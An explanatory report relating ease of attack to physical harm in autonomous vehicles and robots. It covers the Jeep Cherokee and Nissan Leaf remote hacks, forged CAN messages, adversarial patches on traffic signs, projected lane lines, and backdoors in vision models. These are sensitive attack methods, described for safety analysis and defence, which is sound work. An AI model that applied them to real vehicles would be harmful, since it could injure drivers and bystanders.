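# How Ease of Attack Relates to Physical Harm in Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

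## Access, severity and the steps between them

An autonomous vehicle or robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses a movement and carries it out with little or no human control. Examples include robotaxis, lane-keeping cars, factory arms, drones and humanoid robots. These machines share the weaknesses of other computers, but because they move, a successful attack can injure someone. Researchers have misled them with stickers, laser pulses, false satellite signals and commands sent over a network. Some of these attacks need only a printed sheet placed near the road, while others take specialists weeks or months. How the ease of an attack relates to the harm it can do is a separate question from either one alone, and the answer is easy to guess wrong.

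Engineers have traditionally separated safety, which deals with accidental faults such as a worn sensor or a software bug, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From bits to atoms* that the two converge once a machine can move. Aiming a laser at a car's sensor is an attack, but the collision that follows is a safety problem, and a stray reflection can produce the same false reading without an attacker. The standards still mostly follow the old division. Carmakers use ISO 26262 for faults in electronics and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks, so the usual terms for injury and for ease of attack come from different documents.

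### From sensor to actuator

Most automated vehicles run the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects, lanes and traffic lights in the readings and tracks the objects over time. Localization works out where the vehicle is, often with help from satellite signals. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control converts the path into commands for the actuators (the motors and brakes). In *SoK*, a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that industry favours this modular design because engineers can debug it and write safety rules into it.

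A lane-centering system shows the loop on a small scale. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes one in which a camera finds the lane markings and a control module computes the path the car should follow. The module measures how far the car's position and heading differ from that path and converts the difference into a request for steering torque. The steering system takes both the request and the driver's own input into account when it turns the wheels. Some designs cap the request at around 3 newton-metres so that the driver can overpower it. If an attacker shifts the apparent lane line in such a car, the cap still limits how hard the system can steer, even if the camera is completely fooled.

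The attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can feed signals, data or commands into a system, includes every stage of the loop. Sensors are the most exposed part because they must take in whatever is around them. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) points out that interference at this stage bypasses authentication and encryption because it happens before there is any data to protect. A car cannot check the light reaching its camera the way it can check the signature on a software update.

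Attackers can also target the models that interpret the readings. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) distinguish attacks on a vision system's training data, on the model itself and on its inputs. Someone who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that only a particular scene triggers, possibly months later and far away. An attacker who copies the model can privately test inputs on the copy to find ones that fool the original.

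Communication channels are another point of entry. A connected vehicle may exchange messages with other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians' devices and remote networks, and its internal components also exchange messages with one another. Feng and colleagues describe an unauthorised program that joins a robot's internal message system and issues a false speed command, which drives a motor beyond its safe range. The program bypasses the perception software because its command enters after perception and planning have finished. By contrast, a false laser return has to become a false object, and the planner has to react to that object, before the machine moves wrongly. The point of entry therefore determines how many stages could still absorb the error.

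Most of the published research covers attacks from outside the machine. In Shen and colleagues' review, 63.0% of the attacks altered the physical scene, 27.8% exploited a property of a sensor, and 11.1% worked through software or training. These proportions reflect what academics chose to study up to early 2022 and are weak evidence of what attackers would choose.

### What an attacker needs

Access means the reach, knowledge, equipment, money and time an attacker needs to use a route. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, give a similar list from ISO/SAE 21434: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The standard does not list money separately, and its equipment rating can be a poor guide to price. One common attack briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that the chip skips an instruction, such as the one that checks a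 password. Breier and Hou put the price of suitable equipment at tens of US dollars, though the standard's scale would class it as specialised.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the internals of its models. A black-box attacker knows none of this, and either works by trial and error or designs an attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues reviewed assumed white-box knowledge and only 9.3% were black-box, so high success rates in this literature often depend on an unusually well-informed attacker. How unusual is debatable, since anyone with the money can buy a car, or a spare control unit of the same type, and take it apart.

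The time an attack takes is also hard to specify because it depends partly on what is publicly known. The first person to break a component may spend months learning how it behaves. Once that person publishes, a follower needs only the procedure and the same tools. An attack route can therefore go from hard to easy without any change to the machine.

For reach, security analysts mostly rely on four access classes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a general method for grading software flaws. Google Cloud gives short definitions:

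- **Network:** the attacker can be anywhere, up to and including the entire internet.
- **Adjacent:** the attack works only from a neighbouring position in the network. In practice this often means the same local network or short radio range.
- **Local:** the attacker works through the ability to read, write or execute on the machine. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, which reproduces the wording of CVSS version 4, gives a keyboard or a remote terminal session as examples.
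- **Physical:** the attacker must touch or manipulate the vulnerable component, for instance by plugging in a device.

The access class affects the final score. *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (2018) applies CVSS to robots made by Robotis that accepted commands over a network without checking who had sent them. The calculation uses a factor of 0.85 for network access, compared with 0.2 for physical access. One of the example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 converts the class directly into a feasibility rating, from high for network access to very low for physical access.

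Gupta and Passerone describe posters that blend into the road surface and make a camera system perceive obstacles that do not exist. They also describe a mirror that reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Neither attack uses a network, which rules out the network and adjacent classes, and neither involves reading or running anything on the car's computer, which rules out local. Physical looks closest because someone has to go to the site, but its definition requires contact with the vulnerable component, and the person with the poster never comes near the car. An analyst who had to choose would probably still pick physical, and the scale would then grade a paper poster the same way as dismantling a control unit. The scale needs a separate class for attacks on the machine's surroundings. Laser pulses and false satellite signals also fit the existing classes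 poorly, though the range they need makes "adjacent" tolerable.

Even when an attack does require contact, the need for contact is a poor guide to difficulty. Breier and Hou list five attacker profiles, and a vehicle's owner has an unlimited window of opportunity. Owners who disable a speed limiter or a safety monitor endanger other road users as well as themselves.

### Severity, exposure and controllability

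Severity is how badly people would be hurt if the dangerous behaviour occurred, regardless of its likelihood. ISO 26262 grades it alongside exposure and controllability. Exposure is the chance of being in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is the ability of the people involved, including bystanders, to avoid the harm by reacting in time. NHTSA reproduces the classes as follows.

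| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
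| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

One way to assign severity is to use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical scale that runs to 6 for the worst injuries. A hazard is rated S3 if it has more than a 10% probability of causing an injury at level 5 or 6. It is rated S2 if it doesn't qualify as S3 but has more than a 10% probability of causing an injury at level 3 or above.

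The three classes together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which sets how rigorous the engineering must be, from A (least) to D (most). When every class is 1 or higher, the official table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower calls only for ordinary quality management. A potentially fatal hazard (S3) in a very rare situation (E1) that drivers normally handle (C2) adds up to 6, so it gets no ASIL. NHTSA warns that a low rating of this kind does not make the hazard less severe.

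Automation changes how controllable a hazard is. On the six-step scale of driving automation, a Level 2 car steers and brakes but still needs an attentive driver, and a Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited set of conditions. NHTSA considered a lane-centering system that steers too little and lets the car drift out of its lane. The agency rated the hazard B for a Level 2 car with an engaged driver, and D for a Level 2 car with a distracted driver and for all higher levels. For Levels 4 and 5, it assumed the worst controllability class because some of those vehicles may have no steering wheel. NHTSA cites one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. At 100 km/h, a car travels roughly 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres in 10 seconds.

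These scales apply imperfectly to attacks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the part of ISO 26262 that contains the hazard analysis, concerns malfunctioning electronics, and a camera that accurately records a deceptive poster has not malfunctioned. Severity carries over without much trouble, because the reason for a collision does not change the injuries it causes. Exposure does not carry over, because it measures how often dangerous situations arise by chance, whereas an attacker can wait for a bend, a crowd or a wet night. A low exposure class should therefore offer little reassurance about attacks.

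### Mass and speed

A rough ceiling on severity comes from physics. A moving body carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its speed, and an impact has only the energy of the colliding bodies to spend, plus whatever their motors go on adding. A 2,000 kg car at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) carries

½ × 2,000 × 13.9² ≈ 193,000 joules, or 193 kJ.

A 70 kg humanoid robot walking at 1.5 metres per second carries

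½ × 70 × 1.5² ≈ 79 joules.

At 50 km/h, the car carries about 2,400 times as much kinetic energy as the robot. Even at walking pace, 5 km/h, it carries about 24 times as much. An attacker who fully controls the robot's legs can therefore do far less harm in a collision than one who only delays the car's brakes. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, slowing from 50 to 25 km/h removes three quarters of it, so an attack that delays braking by a second can make an injury much worse even if the car still stops.

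The ceiling has exceptions. If the humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, seven times its kinetic energy when walking. A knife concentrates force. A push of 50 newtons is harmless through a flat palm, but it produces a hundred times as much pressure on one square millimetre as on one square centimetre. Hot oil from a pan can burn someone however slowly the robot moves. A closing joint can crush a finger while hardly moving, because the motor keeps pushing. For collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence, the specification ISO/TS 15066 therefore lists human limits for force and pressure as well as energy, as Feng and colleagues note.

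Cars are also an exception when an attacker stops one in a fast lane, because the stationary car has no kinetic energy but a lorry coming up behind can hit it with a great deal. Harm can also occur without injury. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which a car brakes so abruptly for a pedestrian with a dog that it alarms both its passenger and the pedestrian. Nobody is hurt, so the ISO scale would rate the event S0.

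### Three factors and two hypotheses

System safety usually treats risk as a function of severity and likelihood. For attacks it helps to split the likelihood in two:

expected harm = (chance that someone tries) × (chance that the error reaches the actuators, given a try) × (harm if it does)

Access mainly affects the first factor, because more people can use an easier route, though an attacker with better knowledge can also raise the second. The third factor is the chance that nobody manages to avoid the harm (controllability) multiplied by how bad the harm is (severity). The formula describes one machine and one route. If a single flaw exposes a whole fleet, the total grows with the number of machines, which is a reason to worry about network access regardless of how severe any single crash is.

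People tend to overlook the middle factor, which is whether an attack that fools one part, such as an object detector tested alone (component-level success), changes what the whole machine physically does (a system-level effect). Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection could succeed up to 98% of the time and still fail to affect object tracking, which can keep following an object when the detector briefly misses it. An error about a distant object may also correct itself before the car needs to brake. Sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate, gives the machine another chance to reject a false reading. Yet only 25.4% of the works in the review tested any system-level effect, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most popular target. Comparable reviews of drone security found such tests in every attack paper, so the omission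 isn't inevitable, although the price of a real automated car, around $250,000, explains some of it.

There are two simple hypotheses about how ease of attack relates to physical harm. The first is that the easy routes do the most harm, because sensors must stay exposed to the world, many people can reach them, and their data determines where a heavy vehicle goes. The second is that the harmful routes are hard, because manufacturers guard steering and brakes more closely than anything else and later processing stages filter out most crude deceptions. A printed patch that fools a detector without changing how the car drives would count against the first hypothesis, while a powerful robot that accepts movement commands from anyone within radio range would count against the second.

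Both could also fail at once, if harm depends mostly on something other than ease, such as how close to the actuators an attack enters. Mass is the obvious confounder. If small robots turn out to be easy to hijack and cars difficult, harder attacks would look more harmful simply because cars are heavier, even if the easiest way into each car were also the most dangerous. Comparing different routes into the same machine avoids this problem.

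## Remote control of a car through its communication links

Between 2014 and 2016, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek attacked the same model of car, the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, over Wi-Fi, over a cellular network and through a cable. The car's mass was the same in each attack, so it can't explain any difference in harm.

In 2010, academics from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego sent messages into a car's internal network that stopped its engine and affected its brakes. Critics replied that an attacker with that much physical access could cut a cable instead. The academics got in remotely a year later, but they did not name the car or publish the details. When Miller and Valasek then took control of a Ford and a Toyota through a wired connection, Toyota responded that the industry's focus was on remote attacks. Partly to answer the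 objection about physical access, Valasek and Miller (2015) described a remote attack on a car nobody had modified in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*.

### The network inside the car

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units, each controlling a function such as the brakes, door locks or engine. Most of them exchange messages over a controller area network (CAN), a shared cable on which every message reaches every unit. A standard CAN message carries a label for its content and up to eight bytes of data, but no proof of which unit sent it. The power steering unit therefore cannot verify whether a torque request came from the parking system or the radio.

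How badly a forged message can hurt someone therefore depends on which unit receives it and what that unit does in response. A forged message to a lock can help a thief, while one to the steering can send the car into oncoming traffic. Valasek and Miller could steer a car with forged messages only because driver-assistance features such as automatic parking and lane keeping require a steering unit that accepts commands from the car's network.

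The Cherokee had two CAN networks. One connected the brakes, steering, engine, transmission and airbag controller, and the other comfort features such as the doors, seats and climate control. The entertainment unit behind the dashboard touchscreen was connected to both. Valasek and Miller had compared the designs of many vehicles and picked the Cherokee partly for this simple layout, so it was a more promising target than a typical car of its time.

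### From a phone to the brakes

The researchers first got in through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres. They assumed that few owners paid the $34.99 a month it cost. Then they found that they could reach the same opening over the car's cellular connection. They expected the carrier, Sprint, to block traffic between its customers' devices, but it did not, and Valasek in Pittsburgh could contact the Jeep in St. Louis. An attacker needed a device on Sprint's network, such as a prepaid phone. Under a strict reading of the CVSS access classes, this might count as "adjacent" access, even though the attack could work from anywhere in the United States.

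Getting control of the entertainment unit took little skill after that. A service meant for communication among the unit's own programs accepted commands from anyone who connected, and one of its functions was designed to run any command it received. Fiat Chrysler already knew about the opening when the researchers reported it. According to FCA US's *RA3/4 Improved Vehicle Security Protection* (2015), an outside security test had found it nine months earlier, in January 2014.

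The next step was harder because the entertainment unit's main processor could not send CAN messages, although a second chip beside it could. The researchers rewrote that chip's software through its normal update mechanism, which did not check where the new code came from. Miller (2019) wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that he doubts they would have gone beyond demonstrating a hacked radio if the chip had verified the code.

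After rewriting the chip, the researchers could send any message, but the car did not respond to all of them. The FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a joint warning with NHTSA, groups the results by speed. At any speed, the researchers could operate the door locks, turn signals, tachometer, radio and climate control, and read the car's location. They could shut down the engine, disable the brakes or steer only at about 5 to 10 mph.

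Two checks limited the Jeep attack to low speeds. Mechanics use diagnostic messages for tasks such as bleeding the brakes, during which the brake pedal doesn't work. Most control units ignore these messages when the car is moving faster than 5 to 10 mph. Steering and automatic braking use ordinary messages, which aren't subject to this speed limit, but the genuine module keeps sending its own at the same time. The Toyota Prius's brakes followed whichever messages arrived more often, so an attacker only had to send more than the module did. The Jeep treated conflicting messages as a fault and switched the feature off. To steer it, the researchers first had to silence the parking module with a diagnostic message, which worked only at low speed.

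These checks did more to limit the harm than any defense at the point of entry, though they appear to be meant for faulty electronics and careless mechanics. A car at 60 mph has 144 times the kinetic energy it has at 5 mph.

The FBI's list of functions does not include the transmission, which the researchers also disabled. *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a Wired reporter who was driving the Jeep on an interstate highway when they did so. The reporter narrowly avoided a semi-trailer, rolled down an exit ramp and got the transmission working again by switching the ignition off and on. Later, in an empty lot, the researchers cut the brakes and the Jeep slid into a ditch. The highway incident was probably more dangerous because of the fast traffic behind the Jeep.

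### Steering at speed, by cable

In 2016 Miller and Valasek returned to the same Jeep and got past the remaining checks. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) describes videos of the car turning hard enough at speed to leave skid marks, and of another turn that put it in a ditch. Miller and Valasek could also make the car accelerate or brake suddenly. This time they had connected to its diagnostic port, according to Threatpost, a security news site. Fiat Chrysler replied that they had not shown a new way to get in remotely, and that its earlier fixes ruled out a remote version of the attack. The researchers disputed that the fixes ruled it out.

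The apparent link between difficulty and harm in these two results came mostly from the order in which the researchers solved the problems. The remote attack could steer only at very low speed, and the attack that could steer at higher speed needed someone inside the car with a laptop cabled to the diagnostic port. But the cable replaced only the first part of the remote route, which the 2015 work had already opened. The steering unit receives the same message whether it comes from the laptop or from a rewritten chip in the radio. Someone with both pieces of work could therefore plausibly have steered an unrepaired Jeep at speed from another state. Miller's later account describes the two as a single progression, with remote entry first and then, after more research, steering and braking at speed.

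Learning to command the control units remained difficult in both years. Valasek and Miller had earlier spent a year working out the right messages for the Ford and the Toyota. Fiat Chrysler called the 2016 methods costly and slow, and the pair agreed that the average person did not need to worry about them.

### Cutting the path

Carmakers can stop an attacker who has broken into the car's radio from reaching the steering. Segmentation puts the units that communicate with the outside world on a different network from the units that move the car. A gateway, a device between the networks, passes only messages on an approved list. For example, it might let the entertainment system request the car's speed but would block a request for steering torque.

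A comparison with Audi suggests how much the layout matters. Harman, which made the Jeep's entertainment unit, also supplied Audi. According to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*, Harman told NHTSA that Audi's units did not have the same flaws because their hardware and software differed. Audi added that it kept its online services on a separate module and separated the car's systems with a gateway. These are the companies' own descriptions, and nobody appears to have attacked an Audi as persistently as the Jeep.

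A gateway protects the car only as long as the attacker cannot reprogram it. The Jeep's second chip was in effect a gateway. The Tesla Model S also had one, between the entertainment unit and the driving controls, and researchers at Keen Security Lab reprogrammed it in 2016 using much the same method as in the Jeep attack. Tesla then added code signing, which makes the chip reject new software unless it carries a digital signature that only the manufacturer can produce.

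Message authentication works at the other end of the path. The Jeep's steering messages already included a one-byte checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. A checksum catches accidental corruption, but anyone who knows the formula can calculate it, and the researchers found the formula in the parking module's software. An authentication code also depends on a secret key, which the parking module and the steering unit would share and the radio would lack. Adding a counter stops an attacker from replaying a recorded genuine message. However, the messages carry only eight bytes of data, which leaves little room for a code. Authentication also doesn't help if the attacker takes over the parking module, which holds the key.

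The Jeep had no way to detect attacks. Miller recalled attacking it hundreds of times and reprogramming its control units tens of times without the car ever reporting a problem to Chrysler or taking any significant defensive action.

### The Nissan Leaf and newer designs

Ten years later, at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2025, the Hungarian security firm PCAutomotive showed that it could take over a 2020 Nissan Leaf. newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025) describes how the firm entered the entertainment system by Bluetooth and then moved through the internal networks. The car had a gateway, but its weak filtering let commands through to the steering, according to CyberInsider's *Nissan Leaf remotely hacked via Bluetooth and DNS attack*.

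The firm controlled the locks, horn, mirrors, windows, lights and wipers, and could track the car and record conversations inside it. It also turned the steering wheel, both while the car was parked and while it was moving. TechSpot's *Hackers show how they can fully control your 2020 Nissan Leaf remotely* lists braking among the functions the firm controlled, but Centro's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025) specifically excludes the brakes and the throttle. An explicit exclusion is less likely to be a mistake than an item in a list, so control of the brakes is best treated as unconfirmed.

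The Leaf was harder to get into than the Jeep in one respect, because the attacker first had to come within Bluetooth range and get someone in the car to respond to a prompt, which TechSpot reports was not difficult. After that, the attacker could control the car over the internet from anywhere. An attacker would have to repeat the first step for each car, so this attack would spread slowly.

The 2020 Leaf also predates the full application of UN Regulation No. 155, which makes cybersecurity management a condition for selling new cars in many countries. Car hardware has changed since then. *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems* (Simon, Hammi and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from many small control units to a few powerful computers, often running software related to Linux. Its survey of car models shows that most manufacturers pair an Android or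 Linux entertainment system with a different operating system for driving functions, commonly QNX, which holds the highest ISO 26262 rating. Automotive Grade Linux, a common choice for entertainment, has no formal automotive certification.

When two such systems share a computer, software has to keep them apart. Simon and colleagues count flaws that let a program escape from its compartment among the most serious for these vehicles. An attacker in the entertainment system could use such a flaw to reach the other system, without having to rewrite a gateway chip as in the Jeep attack. This might take less work, since Linux-type systems have many published flaws, but it is still unclear how many of them an attacker could use in a car.

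### One flaw, many cars

The Jeep attack took months to develop, but most of that work did not have to be repeated for a second car. Miller wrote that he and Valasek could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room, provided it was switched on. The owner did not have to click on anything. Each compromised car could also search for others, so Valasek and Miller warned that someone could write a worm, a program that spreads from car to car on its own.

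They tried to estimate the number of vulnerable cars with a method that ecologists use for animal populations. The fewer animals from a first catch that reappear in a second, the larger the estimated population. One scan of Sprint's network found 2,695 vehicles with only 21 duplicates, which gave an estimate of about 382,000, with a range from 292,000 to 471,000. The recall eventually covered 1,416,903 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017). The estimate may have been so low because the method assumes that every car is equally likely to turn up in a scan, while cars that are parked most of the week are less likely to.

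The attack's entry point also worked on Ram pickups, Dodge Vipers and several other models, because they had the same vulnerable entertainment unit. The messages that control steering and brakes vary by model, though, so an attacker would have had to work them out for each one. A worm could therefore have read locations across the whole fleet long before it could have disabled the brakes in every model.

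In the recall filing, Fiat Chrysler did not concede that the cars had a defect, and maintained that an attack required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write code. Those requirements fit the first attack, but someone copying it would have needed much less. In a joint warning, however, the FBI and NHTSA treated the flaw as an unreasonable risk because the attack reached critical controls, the number of cars was huge, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work.

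Defenders could also act on the whole fleet at once. Fiat Chrysler released a software update on July 16, 2015, and Sprint then closed the long-range route to every car, on July 22 according to the recall filing or July 24 according to the researchers. That left a Wi-Fi attack from within about 30 metres, which could reach only the roughly 3% of cars (some 42,500) whose owners paid for the hotspot. Updating the cars took far longer because the company mailed USB drives to the owners. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records 38% of the vehicles as repaired by October 2015 and almost 99% by July 2017.

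There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to hurt people. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004* summarises 30 reports of suspected hacking that NHTSA's investigators reviewed. Owners or the company submitted 26 of them after the Wired article appeared. Most were about things like the radio or air conditioning, and the investigators confirmed none. This is some evidence that few people tried, but it isn't conclusive because, according to Miller, the attack left almost no forensic trace.

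### Different attacks on the same small vehicle

The Jeep and Leaf cases show what network attacks can do, but they don't compare them with attacks on the car's perception. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) makes that comparison on a small wheeled research robot that follows a track with a single camera. A neural network uses each image to pick a point on the road ahead, and a controller steers towards it. The researchers ran every attack 10 times, with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack in each run.

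Image perturbation took two forms. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack, calculates in one step how to change each pixel to increase the neural network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps. Network interception meant altering either the incoming camera images or the outgoing steering target, and denial of service meant delaying or dropping images. The projected feature attack used a projector beside the track to cast false lane lines on the floor.

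The steering deviation in the table is the average difference between the steering value under attack and the normal average, in the robot's own steering units. A negative drop in frame rate means the rate rose slightly.

| Attack | Where it enters | Steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.018 | |
| Projected lane lines | Scene | 0.274 | −4.0% |
| Noise added to images | Camera stream | 0.196 | 1.2% |
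| False road images | Camera stream | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| Images delayed | Camera stream | 0.067 | 75.4% |
| Images dropped | Camera stream | 0.083 | 74.8% |
| FGSM | Network input | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| PGD | Network input | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Altered steering target | After the network | 0.723 | 0.3% |

On this robot, at least, the projector attack affected the steering as much as FGSM did, though it was much easier to carry out. FGSM required the attacker to already have access to the robot's software and a complete copy of the model, while the projector attack worked through the scene and required only a place to stand.

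Altering the steering target had the largest average effect, which fits the idea that harm rises as an attack enters closer to the motors. But this result is uncertain, because its standard deviation was 0.708, almost as large as the average, and it is the only attack in the comparison whose effect on steering was not statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that the attacks have different aims, so their numbers do not form a simple ranking. Still, someone who can already change the images inside the software has little reason to use PGD, which increased processing time by 3,360%, when changing the steering target directly adds about 2%.

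These robots moved at 1 to 2 metres per second, had no second sensor to check the camera against, and ran without defences. The researchers did not measure whether the robots left their lane or hit anything. The steering measure probably understates the effect of denial of service, because a steering command can have a normal value and still arrive too late. A 75% drop from the robot's nominal 30 images a second leaves one image every 0.13 seconds. At that rate, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 20 centimetres between images, while a car at 100 km/h would travel 3.7 metres.

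## Printed patches on traffic signs

A printed patch is a sticker or poster whose pattern makes an object detector misread the scene. It is probably the cheapest way to interfere with a vehicle's perception, and it requires no electronics, radio link or contact with the car. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed their patches on ledger-size paper and joined the sheets into full-size stop signs.

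Most of the work goes into designing the pattern. The attacker starts with a detector whose internals are public and adjusts the pattern until that detector no longer detects the sign. Carmakers don't publish their detectors, so an attacker targeting a production car uses the public model as a surrogate, which researchers call a transfer attack. A hiding patch goes on a real sign. An appearing attack uses a separate poster that the detector identifies as a sign, though passers-by may take it for an advertisement or graffiti.

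Anyone can hide a stop sign with a bag or put up a convincing fake, and both would work on human drivers too. A similar objection in the early car-hacking debate was that an attacker could just cut a cable. The main advantage of a patch is concealment, because people still see a stop sign, perhaps a slightly vandalised one, and may not hurry to replace it.

### Tests on four production cars

Few studies so far have traced an attack through to a failure of the whole vehicle. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) searched for such studies in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* and selected 21 papers from 9,748 search results.

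Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling US brands, which the researchers agreed not to identify. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

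The researchers chose three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and made each with two different surrogates. That gave six patches per function and 30 combinations. They drove past each patched sign three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or just as the car passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed every unaltered sign.

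Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that read both stop signs and speed-limit signs, but none of the six patches affected its speed-limit function.

Published success rates were a poor guide to which patches would work. FTE had the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had demonstrated it on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed in all ten of its combinations. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, but produced one of the two successes. To fool a particular car, an attacker would therefore have to try patches on that model, which is not hard for someone who can rent one.

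The tests had several limits. The researchers had to rebuild the attacks because none of the originals came with code. They ran each combination only three times, which is too few to distinguish a patch that never works from one that works occasionally. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

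Speed may matter more, because the cars drove at only 5 mph, for safety, on the roof of a car park. At that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph on an ordinary street. The extra time to recognise each sign probably made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

### Signs that the car remembers

The researchers suspected that the way cars store signs explained part of the gap. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops a vanished object after about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign's type and position until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

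It makes sense for a car to memorise signs, since a lorry may block the view of one that still applies. But this makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose a patch fails throughout the far half of the approach and works throughout the near half, for an average success rate of 50%. A hiding patch would fail every time, because the car has already memorised the real sign by the halfway point. An appearing patch would succeed every time, because the car memorises the false sign in the near half.

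The paper turns this into two formulas. Divide the approach into *n* segments and measure how often the patch fools the detector in each one. Call the rate in segment *i* hᵢ for a hiding attack and aᵢ for an appearing attack. If the approach is *d* metres long, the car travels at speed *v* and it needs time *t* to memorise a sign, it has d/(vt) chances to do so. The estimated success rates for the whole system are

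SysHA = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)]^(d/nvt)

SysHA is the chance that a hiding attack works at every opportunity, and SysAA is the chance that an appearing attack works at least once.

In a simplified, hypothetical example, a car has 20 chances to memorise a sign, each independent of the others. A hiding attack must work at every chance, so one that works 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

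The 20 chances are unlikely to be independent. Consecutive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle in the same light, so if it fails in one frame it will probably fail in the next. In the extreme case, where all 20 chances turn out the same way, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. The number of chances is also uncertain. The parked-car tests showed that one second is enough to memorise a sign, but not the minimum time needed. If a car needed the full second, it would have just over two chances in 30 metres at 30 mph, and the hiding attack would succeed about 79% of the time and the appearing attack about 21%.

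Wang and colleagues average over a range of memorisation times and typical street speeds, and find that published hiding attacks have low system-level success even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. RP2's success rate falls from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% for the system, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. FTE fails mostly because it hid the sign in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, compared with 88.9% within 5 metres, and a single weak stretch is enough for the car to memorise the sign. SIB's appearing version fooled the detector only about a third as often per frame as its hiding version, but its estimated system-level success is 87.6%, nearly twice as high.

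Memorization doesn't explain the results on the four cars well, however. The car that read only stop signs was the one that didn't memorize them, so it should have been the easiest to attack, but all six patches failed on it. Two patches worked on a car that did memorize stop signs. With so few cars, this could easily be chance, but differences between the manufacturers' detectors probably mattered at least as much as memorization.

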